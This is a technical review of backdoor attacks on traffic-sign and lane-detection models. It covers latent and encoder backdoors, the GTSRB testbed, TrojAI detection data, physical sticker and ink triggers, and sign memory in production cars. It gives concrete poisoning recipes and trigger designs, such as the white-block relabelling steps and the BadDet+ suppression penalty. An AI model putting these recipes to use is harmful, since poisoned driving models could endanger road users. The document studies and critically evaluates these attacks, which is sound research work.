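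Yao and colleagues also ran what they call a real-world attack. They took 16 smartphone photographs of stop signs in the street and used them as the target-class images. The success rate was again 100%, and it averaged 67.1% with a single photograph. This shows that an attacker can use a few phone pictures and needs no access to the student's data. However, German and US stop signs look almost the same, so the teacher had probably already learned most of what it needed to recognize this class.

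The researchers used the photographs only to train the network to recognize a stop sign. Despite the test's name, they added the trigger digitally, pasting a square that covered 4% of the image into the bottom right corner. In a tight crop of a round or octagonal sign, that corner is mostly background, where a physical sticker would have nothing to attach to.

The attack also can't use an ordinary object as its trigger, as backdoors usually can. When the researchers tried 100 random patterns in place of the computed one, success stayed below 20%. A printed pattern would have to keep its detail at a distance and in poor light. In a test on face recognition, blurring the input reduced the attack's success faster than it reduced the model's accuracy, which suggests the pattern is fairly fragile.

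It is also unclear how much of the 100% comes from the backdoor. The attacker computes a pattern that looks like the target class to a network, much as in a test-time attack, so the trigger might also work on some students trained from teachers without a backdoor. Yao and colleagues report those students' accuracy on clean images, but not how often the trigger works on them.

For the attack to work, the student model must also include the target class, which is likely for stop signs, and its developer must not retrain the poisoned layers. Yao and colleagues tested this second condition on a 16-layer face-recognition network with the backdoor in layer 14. Retraining any earlier layer as well reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. They did not repeat the test on signs, but the earliest layer at which the attack worked well in the sign network was the sixth of eight, the last convolutional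 layer. A developer who also retrained some of the earlier convolutional layers would probably have removed the backdoor.

But retraining more layers takes more data. With a fixed training set, the face network's accuracy fell as the student retrained more layers, and tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the last one. The need for data is a serious problem for a small developer with a few thousand images, but should be less of one for a car maker with a large collection of its own sign images. Yao and colleagues warn, though, that an attacker with more data and computing power might plant the backdoor in an earlier layer.

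### Backdoored image encoders

Many newer vision models start with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. In a common version, an encoder learns to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, so that altered copies of one picture get similar vectors and different pictures get different ones. A developer can then freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its vectors. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes how attacks on such encoders began with poisoned training images, then moved to changing the weights directly, and more recently to using invisible triggers.

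In *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), the attacker starts with a clean encoder, a set of unlabelled pictures and at least one "reference" picture of the target class, which could come from the internet. The attacker then retrains the encoder to give any picture with the trigger nearly the same vector as the reference picture, while keeping the original vectors for the reference picture and all clean pictures. A classifier built on this encoder should then give a triggered picture whatever label it gives the reference picture.

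One test used GTSRB, with a white square as the trigger and a priority sign as the target. A car that misclassified other signs this way would wrongly infer that it had right of way. The encoders had learned from general collections of small pictures, not from traffic scenes. The table gives the results for two of them. Success is the share of triggered test images that the classifier labeled as the priority sign.

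| Pictures used to train the encoder | Attack success rate | Baseline success score | Clean accuracy, honest encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 98.64% | 2.79% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| STL10 | 95.04% | 1.67% | 76.12% | 76.63% |

The low baselines make this stronger evidence than the latent-backdoor result, because they show that the white square has almost no effect by itself. Even when the researchers planted the backdoor with 10,000 photographs of food and only one reference sign, the success rate was still 93.27%.

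The attack fails if the finished classifier misclassifies the reference picture. In a test on everyday objects, three different pictures of trucks gave success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The attacker cannot check a picture in advance because the victim has not built the classifier yet. Using several references can reduce this risk, and using all three truck pictures together gave a success rate of 99.24%.

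These sign classifiers were far from usable in a car. Even with an encoder that had no backdoor, they misread about one in five signs without the trigger. The trigger covered nearly a tenth of each 32-pixel-wide image and was always in the bottom right corner, regardless of where the sign was. Jia and colleagues chose GTSRB as one of several standard image datasets, and their results are better evidence about encoders than about driving.

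The sign result seems repeatable. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a publicly available backdoored encoder and trained a single new layer on top to read German signs. The attack succeeded 98.79% of the time. They then repaired the encoder with further training on a small set of clean images, using a method designed to move its weights well away from their backdoored values. This reduced the attack's success rate to 1.68%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 81.12% to 77.57%.

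Ordinary retraining may not remove a backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports a backdoor in CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on pictures and captions, that still worked 94.17% of the time on average after further training on 30,000 clean images. This seems to conflict with the 0% success rate that Yao and colleagues found when a student model retrained the earlier layers. However, the two studies used different attacks and models, and the CLIP test made only three passes over the clean images, so the encoder's weights may not have changed much. The CLIP study also measured success on tasks that combine images with language, not on signs. Even with these differences, a developer could not assume that a brief round of retraining had made a downloaded encoder safe.

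Recent work on encoders has focused on hiding the trigger. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, trained a second network to compute a different, almost invisible change for each picture. On German signs, the attack succeeded 93.14% to 96.43% of the time, depending on the encoder's training data, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. The best of the four earlier methods they compared it with succeeded 76.53% to 82.45% of the time.

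This progress has little to do with stickers, because an attacker cannot put a trigger on a stop sign if software has to compute it separately for every frame and it changes each pixel only slightly. The attacker would have to edit the camera's images inside the car, and anyone with that much access could replace the picture of the sign without needing a backdoor.

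## The German traffic-sign benchmark as a backdoor testbed

Researchers used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) for the sign experiments in both the latent backdoor and the encoder attacks. Many people who study backdoors in general, with no particular interest in cars, use it too. The results are good evidence of how backdoors work on small cropped pictures, but much weaker evidence of how they work on signs on a road.

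### What the dataset contains

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built the dataset for a competition between image classifiers and described it in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011). They recorded about ten hours of video on German roads in daylight and cropped out the signs, leaving a margin of 10% (at least five pixels) around each one. Each sign appeared in many frames as the car approached, so they kept 30 evenly spaced frames per sign. They discarded signs with fewer than 30 frames and sign types with fewer than nine examples.

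*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports a final count of 51,840 images in 43 classes. With 30 images of each sign, the dataset covers only 1,728 physical signs. The signs range from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels. Class sizes are very uneven, and speed limits make up a third of the images.

To compare people with machines, the researchers divided the 12,630 test images among 32 people. They also had one person, the best of eight in a trial, classify all the images.

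| Classifier | All signs | Speed limits | Danger signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of neural networks | 99.46% | 99.47% | 99.07% |
| Best person | 99.22% | 98.32% | 99.21% |
| Average person | 98.84% | 97.63% | 98.67% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 95.68% | 95.37% | 93.73% |

The committee combined several convolutional networks, while linear discriminant analysis is a much simpler statistical method. The human participants viewed isolated crops in an unfamiliar computer program, so we can't conclude from their scores that the networks recognize signs better than drivers do. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which made the dataset, lists 99.71% as the best result on its leaderboard.

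### Why backdoor researchers use it

Experiments on GTSRB take little compute. At 32 × 32 pixels, its 39,209 training images take up about 120 megabytes. This helps when comparing backdoor methods, which may require a separate network for every combination of attack, poisoning rate and architecture. For *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, using GTSRB and three other datasets.

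The task is also nearly solved. One standard network that Wu and colleagues trained without a backdoor classified 98.11% of the test signs correctly. The same type of network reached 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Because a network without a backdoor makes so few mistakes on traffic signs, a wrong answer on a triggered image probably comes from the backdoor, and any drop in accuracy on clean images is easy to see.

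Researchers presumably also choose the benchmark for its subject. A misread stop sign is an obvious danger, and it gives a general paper about backdoors a practical example.

### The standard experiment

The commonest attack is a simplified version of the yellow square from 2017. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, give the settings they used:

1. Take training images of 32 × 32 pixels and choose some of them to poison.
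2. In each chosen image, turn the 3 × 3 block of pixels in the bottom right corner pure white.
3. Change the label to class 0, whatever sign the image shows.
4. Train the network for 50 passes over the data.
5. Add the same white block to test images and count how many the network assigns to class 0. That share is the attack success rate.

Class 0 is the 20 km/h speed limit, so a car with this backdoor would slow down at a patched sign. That could be dangerous on a motorway, but much less so than driving through a stop sign. Class 0 seems to have been chosen as a programming default rather than for its usefulness to an attacker.

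Poisoning rates in BackdoorBench run from 0.1% to 10%. A rate of 10% is still common. *NT-ML* (2025), which proposes a defence, poisons 3,529 GTSRB images, or 10% of the training images, in the attacks that change labels.

An attacker who poisoned 5% of the training set by relabelling images as "20 km/h" would struggle to hide them. The 20 km/h limit is one of the rarest signs in the set, with only about 200 genuine training images. The attack would add roughly 1,960 mislabelled ones, so about nine in ten of the pictures labelled "20 km/h" would show the wrong sign. The Institut für Neuroinformatik supplies the training images in one folder per class, and anyone who sorted the poisoned set the same way and opened the 20 km/h folder would see the problem at once.

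Attacks on GTSRB often succeed more than 90% of the time, as the encoder attacks did. The plain white block is less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that its effect varied more between datasets than that of any other attack they compared, and that it worked less well on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They attributed this to GTSRB being more complex. The success rate rose again on Tiny ImageNet, where they used a larger block.

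The position of the block can matter too. *BackdoorBench* (2024), another version of the benchmark paper, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the block in one place and tested them with it in another. A network trained with the block in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. It is therefore hard to predict how a sign classifier would respond to a sticker placed slightly too high.

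### A sticky note at 32 pixels

The white block is about the right size for a real sticker. Take a 7.5 cm sticky note on a sign 75 cm across. If the crop fits the sign exactly, the note is

7.5 / 75 × 32 = 3.2 pixels

wide and covers about 10 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 1%. With a 10% margin on each side, the crop spans 90 cm, so the note shrinks to 2.7 pixels wide and covers about 7 pixels. A 3 × 3 block has 9.

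The white block's position is as unrealistic as in the latent-backdoor and encoder tests, which also used the bottom right corner. In a crop with that margin, a centred round sign has a radius of 13.3 pixels. The block's nearest point is 13 pixels to the right of the centre and 13 below it, a distance of √(13² + 13²) = 18.4 pixels. The block is therefore about 5 pixels outside the rim, or 14 cm at the scale of the real sign. Without the margin, the sign's radius would be 16 pixels, and the block would still be outside it.

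A digital block is also unnaturally sharp because the experimenter adds it after resizing the image, so it is always nine pure white pixels. A real note is photographed with the sign, before any resizing. On the smallest signs in GTSRB, which are 15 pixels across, the note would be 1.5 pixels wide, and enlarging the crop would blur it into a pale smudge. The sign would have to be 30 pixels across for the note to be three pixels wide.

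Stallkamp and colleagues noted in their 2011 paper that stickers and spray paint often make low-mounted signs, such as "pass on right", harder to read. GTSRB therefore already contains defaced signs with correct labels, and a network would have to learn to distinguish a sticker used as a trigger from other stickers.

### Thirty pictures of the same sign

Consecutive frames of one sign can be nearly identical, so testing on randomly chosen images can overestimate a classifier's accuracy. If a researcher drew a quarter of the 51,840 images at random for testing, practically every sign in the test set would also appear in about 22 training images. The network could then score well by memorizing particular signs with their dirt, lighting and background.

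Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the frames of a sign in the same subset, and they criticised earlier studies for not making clear whether they had done the same. Researchers who use the official test set get this protection automatically. They can lose it if they split the training images again image by image, for instance to set aside clean images for a defence.

Even with a proper split, the 12,630 test images show only 421 signs. A single overexposed sign accounted for more than 15% of the winning committee's errors. This matters when papers compare attacks whose success rates are close together. For an attack that succeeds 95% of the time, 12,630 independent images would give a standard error of

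√(0.95 × 0.05 / 12,630) ≈ 0.2 percentage points.

If all the frames of a sign succeeded or failed together, there would be only 421 independent trials, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The right figure is somewhere between this and the standard error for independent frames. Results also depend on which images the attacker poisons, and Wu and colleagues report that success often varies a lot when researchers repeat an attack with a new random selection. A one-point lead on GTSRB is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

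The repeated frames probably also help the attacker. When an experimenter poisons a random 10% of the images, the chance that a given sign has at least one poisoned frame is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. The network therefore trains on almost every sign both with and without the white block, under different labels, which makes it easy to learn that the block alone accounts for the change in label. Someone who put real stickers on signs before a car filmed them would not get this contrast, because all 30 frames of a chosen sign would contain the sticker, and the same 10% of the data would come from about 130 signs. The digital experiment may therefore overstate how well an attack using the same number of real photographs would work.

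### What a cropped sign leaves out

GTSRB doesn't test whether a network can find a sign in a natural image. Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (2013) created a separate benchmark for that, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences that work on whole-image classifiers do not automatically carry over to object detectors.

Resizing every sign to 32 pixels removes most of the information about its distance. A single success rate for the whole test set then combines distant and near signs, although it matters a great deal to a driver whether a stop sign becomes unreadable at 60 metres or at 5. The test images are also shuffled, which removes the order in which a car would encounter them. A moving car records the same sign in many consecutive frames and may store earlier readings, so an attack that works on 95% of separate images could succeed more or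 less often on the road.

The dataset also covers only part of what a German driver sees. The original video contained 70 types of sign, of which 43 were common enough to keep, and no footage was shot at night. Studying signs in other countries requires other datasets. In *NTD*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2021) used both GTSRB and a second sign dataset, CTSDB, but to test a defence rather than to find out whether a backdoor behaves the same way in two countries.

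Small images may make defences in particular look more effective than they are. Wu and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on GTSRB and the two CIFAR sets, and they called for tests on larger datasets. Even the Tiny ImageNet images in their benchmark are only 64 pixels wide, compared with 1,360 pixels for the frames from the camera that filmed GTSRB in 2010.

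### TrojAI's invented signs

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, needed a different kind of test data for TrojAI, its programme to combat backdoors, which it calls Trojans. The programme page, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, uses the familiar example of a sticky note on a stop sign. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes how the programme builds reference datasets and runs a challenge for software that detects backdoors.

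Unlike GTSRB, which consists of pictures, the TrojAI datasets consist of trained networks, and detection software must determine whether each one contains a backdoor. To develop and score such software, NIST needed many networks that it already knew to be backdoored or clean, so it trained its own on computer-generated pictures.

The pictures show traffic signs that do not exist in any country. NIST placed these signs on photographs of natural scenes and applied various transformations. In the first round, in June 2020, each network had to distinguish five types of sign. In the second, two months later, the number ranged from 5 to 25, depending on the network. The example images for that round measure 256 × 256 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as the images in a typical GTSRB experiment.

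The second-round test set contained 144 networks, and the third-round test set contained 288, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. For the fourth round, NIST released 1,008 networks as training material. Half of the networks in each of these sets had a backdoor. In the third and fourth rounds, NIST used adversarial training, which means training a network on deliberately altered images to make it harder to fool.

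By using generated images, NIST could control the number of classes, the backgrounds and the triggers, and could produce new networks without filming more roads. The images leave out much of what makes GTSRB difficult, such as motion blur, reflections and graffiti on real metal signs. This mattered less for TrojAI than it would in a study of attacks, because the challenge measured how well software could find a backdoor rather than how well a sticker could activate one.

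## Sign triggers on real signs seen from a moving car

Gu and colleagues tested their sign backdoor on a real sign only once, with a photograph of a Post-it note on a stop sign. On the road, the sticker takes up more of the camera image as the car gets closer, so a backdoor may respond at 10 metres but not at 40. Later researchers filmed stickered signs from moving cars, and others tested sign recognition in production vehicles. Nobody appears to have tested a backdoored model in a production car.

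### Stickers filmed from a passing car

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied whether real stickers could set off a backdoor in an object detector. They filmed roadside signs with a phone mounted on the dashboard of a car moving at 30 to 80 km/h. They filmed from 10 to 60 metres away, in direct sunlight and in shade. At 80 km/h, a car goes from 60 metres away to 10 metres away in 2.25 seconds.

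Doan and colleagues used a blue Post-it note and a flower sticker as triggers on signs. They put the flower at the bottom of the sign and tried the note at the top, at the bottom, in both places and just outside the sign. They also used a drone to film cars with stickers on top. The whole collection has 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. Many frames show the same sign, as in GTSRB, so the frame count overstates the size of the test.

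In one group of attacks by Doan and colleagues, the trigger made the detector report eight kinds of sign, including stop, give way and 80 km/h, as a 110 km/h speed limit. In another group, the trigger made the detector miss six kinds of sign, again including stop and give way.

Doan and colleagues' main finding is that digitally pasted triggers did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although the same method works on classifiers. They therefore designed another poisoning method, MORPHING, which they describe as "remarkably successful". It divides a training image into a grid and inserts extra objects with photographed triggers into empty cells. The attacker needs a collection of pictures of these objects and street scenes with enough free space.

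### A second study of the same signs

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested these claims. They trained four object detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street images, and used a digitally pasted blue square as the trigger. They then ran the detectors on Doan and colleagues' images of real signs with real notes.

Dunnett and colleagues compared MORPHING with BadDet, an earlier method that pastes triggers onto objects and changes their labels, and with their own method, BadDet+. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered signs for which the detector reports the attacker's chosen class. A detector can report two classes for the same sign, so they also counted how often it still reported the true class.

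The last column of the table is calculated from those two figures. If the false class appears for 80% of signs and the true class for 22%, the false class must appear without the true one for at least 80 − 22 = 58% of signs, and for at most 100 − 22 = 78%. The results are averages over three placements of the notes, at the top, at the bottom and in both places.

| Detector | Method | False class reported | True class still reported | False class without the true one |
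|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 79.8% | 81.2% | 0–19% |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 85.2% | 44.4% | 41–56% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 94.1% | 99.0% | 0–1% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 89.8% | 26.8% | 63–73% |
| DINO | BadDet | 79.8% | 22.2% | 58–78% |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 81.5% | 18.5% | 63–81% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 82.1% | 21.8% | 60–78% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 67.7% | 30.9% | 37–68% |

Ordinary digital poisoning did much better here than Doan and colleagues' conclusion suggests. BadDet's success rate was 2 to 15 percentage points lower with real stickers than with digital ones, and it beat MORPHING on all four detectors. MORPHING's success rate ranged from 42% to 77%. The second team used its own training set-up and had a competing method to promote, so MORPHING may do better when its inventors run it. But the retest makes it hard to maintain that pasted triggers generally fail on real signs.

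The success rate alone is misleading for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, which can report the true class alongside the false one. With BadDet, Faster R-CNN reported the false class for 94% of the signs and the true class for 99%, so the sticker added a false detection but almost never removed the correct one. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to training, in which FCOS and Faster R-CNN may match several predictions to one object, and some of these can keep the original class. DINO and YOLOv5 match one prediction to each object, so the false class replaces the original.

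BadDet+ suppresses the true class directly by adding a penalty to the training error. For each predicted box that overlaps a triggered sign, the penalty is

−log(1 − σ(z − τ))

where z is the detector's score for the true class, τ is a threshold and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero when z is far below τ and keeps growing as z rises above it. To use it, the attacker must control the training process, which a supplier of poisoned images does not. On YOLOv5 it made the attack worse.

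Making detectors miss a sign was harder. With a sticker attack that deletes the labels of triggered signs from the training data, DINO missed 70% of the real signs, YOLOv5 36%, FCOS 15% and Faster R-CNN under 1%. With BadDet+, the detectors missed between 60% and 85%. Dunnett and colleagues do not give a baseline success score for either kind of attack, so a detector without a backdoor might also have missed some of these signs.

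### Fluorescent ink and other physical triggers

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) painted a heart on signs as the trigger, using ink that is transparent until an attacker turns it red with an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker also trains the model and publishes it for others to download.

The main test used 104 photographs of signs 60 cm across, with the camera and the lamp both 5 metres away. The attack succeeded on at least 94% of the photographs with every model, including two that answer questions about images. This was true whether the aim was to hide a sign, change it into a stop sign or make a blank board look like one.

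At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 5 metres before a sign in 0.36 seconds. At 40 metres, the heart would look one-eighth as wide as it does at 5 metres. Yuan and colleagues found that the attack's success fell significantly when the camera was more than 20 metres away, but they argue that this does not matter because a car acts only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. Their argument holds if the model cannot recognise the sign from further away, but a model that can recognise the true sign at 30 metres will do so before the trigger works.

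The ink also works less well in bright light. Success fell to between 84% and 90% at a brightness of 3,000 lux, and Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux when they tested cars on sunny afternoons. Yuan and colleagues also report 91% to 96% success in a test they label "sunny", which is hard to reconcile with the lower success at 3,000 lux unless the signs were in shade. They acknowledge that they tested only the recognition models, not a complete vehicle.

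Other researchers have tried to make triggers less sensitive to distance and angle. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) varies the trigger's size during training to imitate different viewing distances. *DETOUR* (2026) trains a detector on views of a real mug so that the mug works as a trigger from different directions, but a mug on a road sign would be conspicuous. In the traffic-sign experiments in *Image scaling attacks*, the trigger stays hidden in the training images until software shrinks them. The test images use a physical copy of the trigger instead.

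### From one frame to a whole approach

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If its camera can read a sign from 40 metres, the sign is in view for about 2.9 seconds, or 58 frames at 20 frames per second. An attack success rate of 60% over those frames could mean that the sticker works at random moments, or that it always works within 24 metres and never beyond. The two cases can affect the car very differently.

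An older test-time attack shows how much a detector's output can change during one approach. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes a drive past a printed stop sign whose pattern was designed to make a detector report a person. The detector found nothing at the altered sign in 214 of the 405 frames. These totals alone don't determine what a car would have done, because that depends on how its software combines the frames.

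Suppose a sticker makes a detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but only when the car is close. The table shows the final result under three simple rules.

| | Sticker works within 24 m | Sticker works within 16 m |
|---|---|---|
| Frames misread | 35 of 58 (60%) | 23 of 58 (40%) |
| Majority vote over the approach | Speed limit | Stop |
| Keep the first sign registered | Stop | Stop |
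| Replace it with the latest reading | Speed limit | Speed limit |

A majority vote over the frames of each approach turns a modest difference in per-frame success rates into a complete difference between approaches. Random errors would have a similar effect. Real frames are far from independent, but if 57 frames were, an attack with a 60% chance of success in each frame would win the vote about 94% of the time, and one with a 40% chance would win about 6% of the time.

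The vote also has to finish in time. In the 24-metre case, the false readings outnumber the true ones only once the car is 8 metres from the sign. A car braking at a gentle 3 metres per second squared needs 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h. At 32 metres from the sign, it would have read the sign correctly in every frame so far and should already be braking.

### Production cars that remember signs

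Wang and colleagues studied how real cars combine their readings. They tested four 2023 and 2024 models from popular US brands on the roof of a car park. Two of the models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits.

To test whether the cars retained signs that were no longer visible, the researchers parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, then hid it for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, even when it had been shown for only one second and hidden for a minute. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds after it disappears. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, did not retain the sign.

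Wang and colleagues also worked out what this memory does to an attack. They divide the approach into m windows, each just long enough for the car to register a sign. If an attack has the same chance x of succeeding in every window, and the windows are independent, then

- it hides a real sign for the whole approach with probability x^m;
- it makes a false sign register at least once with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m.

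With x = 90% and a 2.9-second approach, the chance of hiding a sign is about 74% if the car needs a full second to register it, but only 0.2% if a single frame is enough. A false sign would almost certainly register in either case. Wang and colleagues showed only that one second is long enough, so the true chance of hiding a sign from these cars could be anywhere between those two figures. The formula probably underestimates that chance, because a sticker that works in one window is more likely to work in the next.

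An attack with a high average success rate can still fail on a short stretch of road. For one published method of hiding stop signs, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% at 25 to 30 metres, 10% at 5 to 10 metres, and 56.8% on average. Their formula gives a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach, averaged over several speeds and registration times.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on the production cars. The car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on its stop-sign function, while both successful attacks, which worked in all three runs, were on a car that had it. The cars also drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h), taking 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h. This gave them far more chances to detect the true sign than they would have on a road, so the tests may understate how well hiding attacks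 work at normal speeds.

### What memory would do to a sticker attack

Wang and colleagues tested only attacks on models without backdoors, so applying their results to backdoors is inference. The memory would probably make it harder for a sticker to cause the model to misread or miss a real sign, because the camera can see the sign before it can see a small sticker on it.

Suppose a sign is just readable at 16 pixels wide, close to the smallest size in GTSRB, and the camera sees it at that size from 40 metres. A sticker a tenth as wide as the sign would cover 1.6 pixels. Dunnett and colleagues left out triggers narrower than 4 pixels when they poisoned their images, and the sticker reaches that width at 16 metres, when the sign is 40 pixels wide. At about 50 km/h, the car would have driven 24 metres, for 1.7 seconds, with a readable sign and a sticker too small to set off the backdoor. One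 second was enough for three of the production cars to store a sign.

An attacker could use a larger sticker. Doubling its width would double the distance at which it spans 4 pixels, to 32 metres, but would also make it easier for people to notice. A backdoor may respond to a trigger that spans fewer than 4 pixels, especially if the attacker trains it on small, blurred triggers.

The result would then depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which Wang and colleagues leave open for misread signs. If the car keeps its first reading, the sticker has to work from far away, where it is weakest, but if the car uses its latest reading, the sticker has to work only up close. In the cars they tested, a new speed limit appeared on the display only when the car was halfway past the sign, which would leave time for a late misreading to replace the correct one.

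An 80 km/h sign may therefore be a more promising target than a stop sign for a trigger that makes the car read 110 km/h. The correct and incorrect readings would both be speed limits, so one could replace the other. A car that misreads a stop sign as 110 km/h might instead keep both signs in memory. Wang and colleagues expect that if readings can override each other, the driver would see the correct and incorrect signs alternately or together.

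The same reasoning applies to stickers that make signs disappear. BadDet+ had a success rate of 60% to 85% on real signs. Over a 2.9-second approach, that would fall to roughly 23% to 63% if the car needs a full second to register a sign, and lower if it needs less time. A trigger that turns a blank board into a stop sign would benefit from the car's memory, because the fluorescent ink would have to work only long enough for the car to register the false sign once. The attacker could then switch off the lamp.

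### Speed limits from maps

A car can also use its satellite position to look up the speed limit for its stretch of road in a digital map. A sticker on a sign does not change the map, so if the map gives 80 km/h and a backdoored camera model outputs 110 km/h, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the camera reading.

The car still needs a rule for choosing between the camera's reading and the map's when they differ. If it always trusted the map, it would miss roadworks and recently changed limits, and detecting these is one of the main reasons to have a camera. If it always took the lower limit, it would block an attack that raises the limit but not one that turns 80 km/h into 20 km/h. A map helps with stop signs only if it records where they are.

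Wang and colleagues found little evidence that manufacturers combine camera and map data. The websites and manuals of 12 of the 13 brands with camera-based sign recognition, including all the brands they tested, mentioned only the camera. Manuals may omit such details, so this is weak evidence about the software. Maps cannot explain why most attacks failed in the car-park tests, because the signs were temporary and no map would have listed them. A permanent sign on a public road could be on the map, so a test there would have to separate the map's effect from the camera's.

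## The lane errors a backdoor can teach and how they are scored

An attack on a lane detector can partly succeed, so researchers must decide how close a prediction has to be to the attacker's false boundary to count as a success. Some attacks that had no effect appear to score above 50% on the usual measure.

### Four false lanes

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines four errors that an attacker can write into the training annotations. The paper's attack, BadLANE, uses patches of mud as the trigger. In the table, a boundary is a list of points p₁ to p_m, presumably starting at the end nearest the car, and a prime marks a point that the attacker has moved.

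| Error | False boundary | Likely effect on a car that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | ∅ (no points) | Lane-keeping has nothing to follow |
| Straightening | {p₁, …, p_k, p′_k+1, …, p′_m}, with the moved points on a straight line fitted to the first k | The car goes straight on in a bend |
| Rotation | {p₁, p′₂, …, p′_m}, the original curve turned about p₁ by an angle α | The car heads for the next lane or the roadside |
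| Offset | p′_j = p_j + (β, 0) for every point | The car leaves the centre of the lane |

The attacker applies the change to every boundary in the image and deletes any point that ends up outside the frame. Zhang and colleagues rotated the boundaries by 4.5°, and Liao and colleagues rotated them by 9°. Both used an offset of 60 pixels in their main tests.

Disappearance is probably the easiest error for a car to handle, because software can detect that it has no lane and alert the driver. The other three errors give the planner a lane that looks normal.

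An offset of a fixed number of pixels corresponds to a larger distance on the road the farther ahead it is. On a flat road, a camera with a focal length of f pixels shows a sideways distance of X metres, Z metres ahead, as X · f / Z pixels. A shift of β pixels therefore corresponds to β · Z / f metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an offset of 60 pixels moves the boundary 0.6 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 1.8 metres, or half a motorway lane, at 30 metres. The planner receives a lane that veers away from the true one by about 3.4°, so the offset is closer to a change of direction than to a sideways shift on the road.

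### Rotation angle

Han and colleagues measure how far the backdoor turns the car's apparent direction of travel. They use three points in the camera frame: the car's position P_s, the true destination P_g and the predicted destination P_t. Each destination is the midpoint between the far ends of the lane's two boundaries. The rotation angle is the angle between the arrows from the car to the two destinations:

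α = arccos[ (P_sP_g · P_sP_t) / (|P_sP_g| × |P_sP_t|) ]

Suppose the car is at (640, 720), the bottom centre of a 1280 × 720 image. The true lane boundaries end at (600, 300) and (680, 300), so the true destination is (640, 300). A backdoored model predicts that they end at (400, 300) and (480, 300), which puts the predicted destination at (440, 300). The arrows from the car to the true and predicted destinations are (0, −420) and (−200, −420), with lengths of 420 and 465.2. The cosine of the angle between them is 420² / (420 × 465.2) = 0.903, so the rotation angle is about 25.5°.

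Han and colleagues also report the angle for models without a backdoor. On images with the cones, a clean version of LaneATT, an anchor-based detector, was off by 0.9° on average, while the backdoored versions averaged 25.7°, so the cones alone did not cause the turn.

The angle is measured in the image, though, and can differ from the change in heading on the road. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the 200-pixel shift in the example corresponds to a change in heading of about 11°, less than half the rotation angle. The formula also uses only the far ends of the boundaries, gives the same value for shifts to the left and right, and is undefined if the lane disappears.

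Zhang and colleagues reject the measure for a different reason. If an attacker wants a rotation of 4.5° and the model produces 30°, the attacker has not done better, because the prediction is further from the intended lane.

### The share of points on the false lane

Zhang and colleagues instead adapt the accuracy score of the TuSimple benchmark. As *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection* (2018) explains, a TuSimple label gives the horizontal position of each lane boundary at a fixed series of image rows. A predicted point is correct if it lies within a threshold, usually 20 pixels, of the labelled one. To get an attack success rate, Zhang and colleagues replace the true label with the attacker's false one:

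ASR = Σ C*_i / Σ S*_i

Here S*_i is the number of points in the false label for image i, and C*_i is the number of those points that the model predicts to within 20 pixels. The formula cannot score disappearance, because the false label then has no points, so Liao and colleagues instead measure the share of lanes that vanished.

Han and colleagues had already considered scoring attacks by counting points. They decided against it because a prediction that misses the false lane by 21 pixels counts the same as one that misses it by 200, so two attacks with the same score can have very different effects.

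The score also inherits weaknesses from the TuSimple benchmark. *PolyLaneNet* (2020), a paper on a polynomial lane detector, calls the benchmark's metric "too permissive". Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, find no justification for its 20-pixel threshold. They also object that it weights all points and lanes equally, although nearby points matter more for steering and the car follows only its own lane. In an image with four boundaries, half the points in an attack's score may belong to lines that do not border the car's lane.

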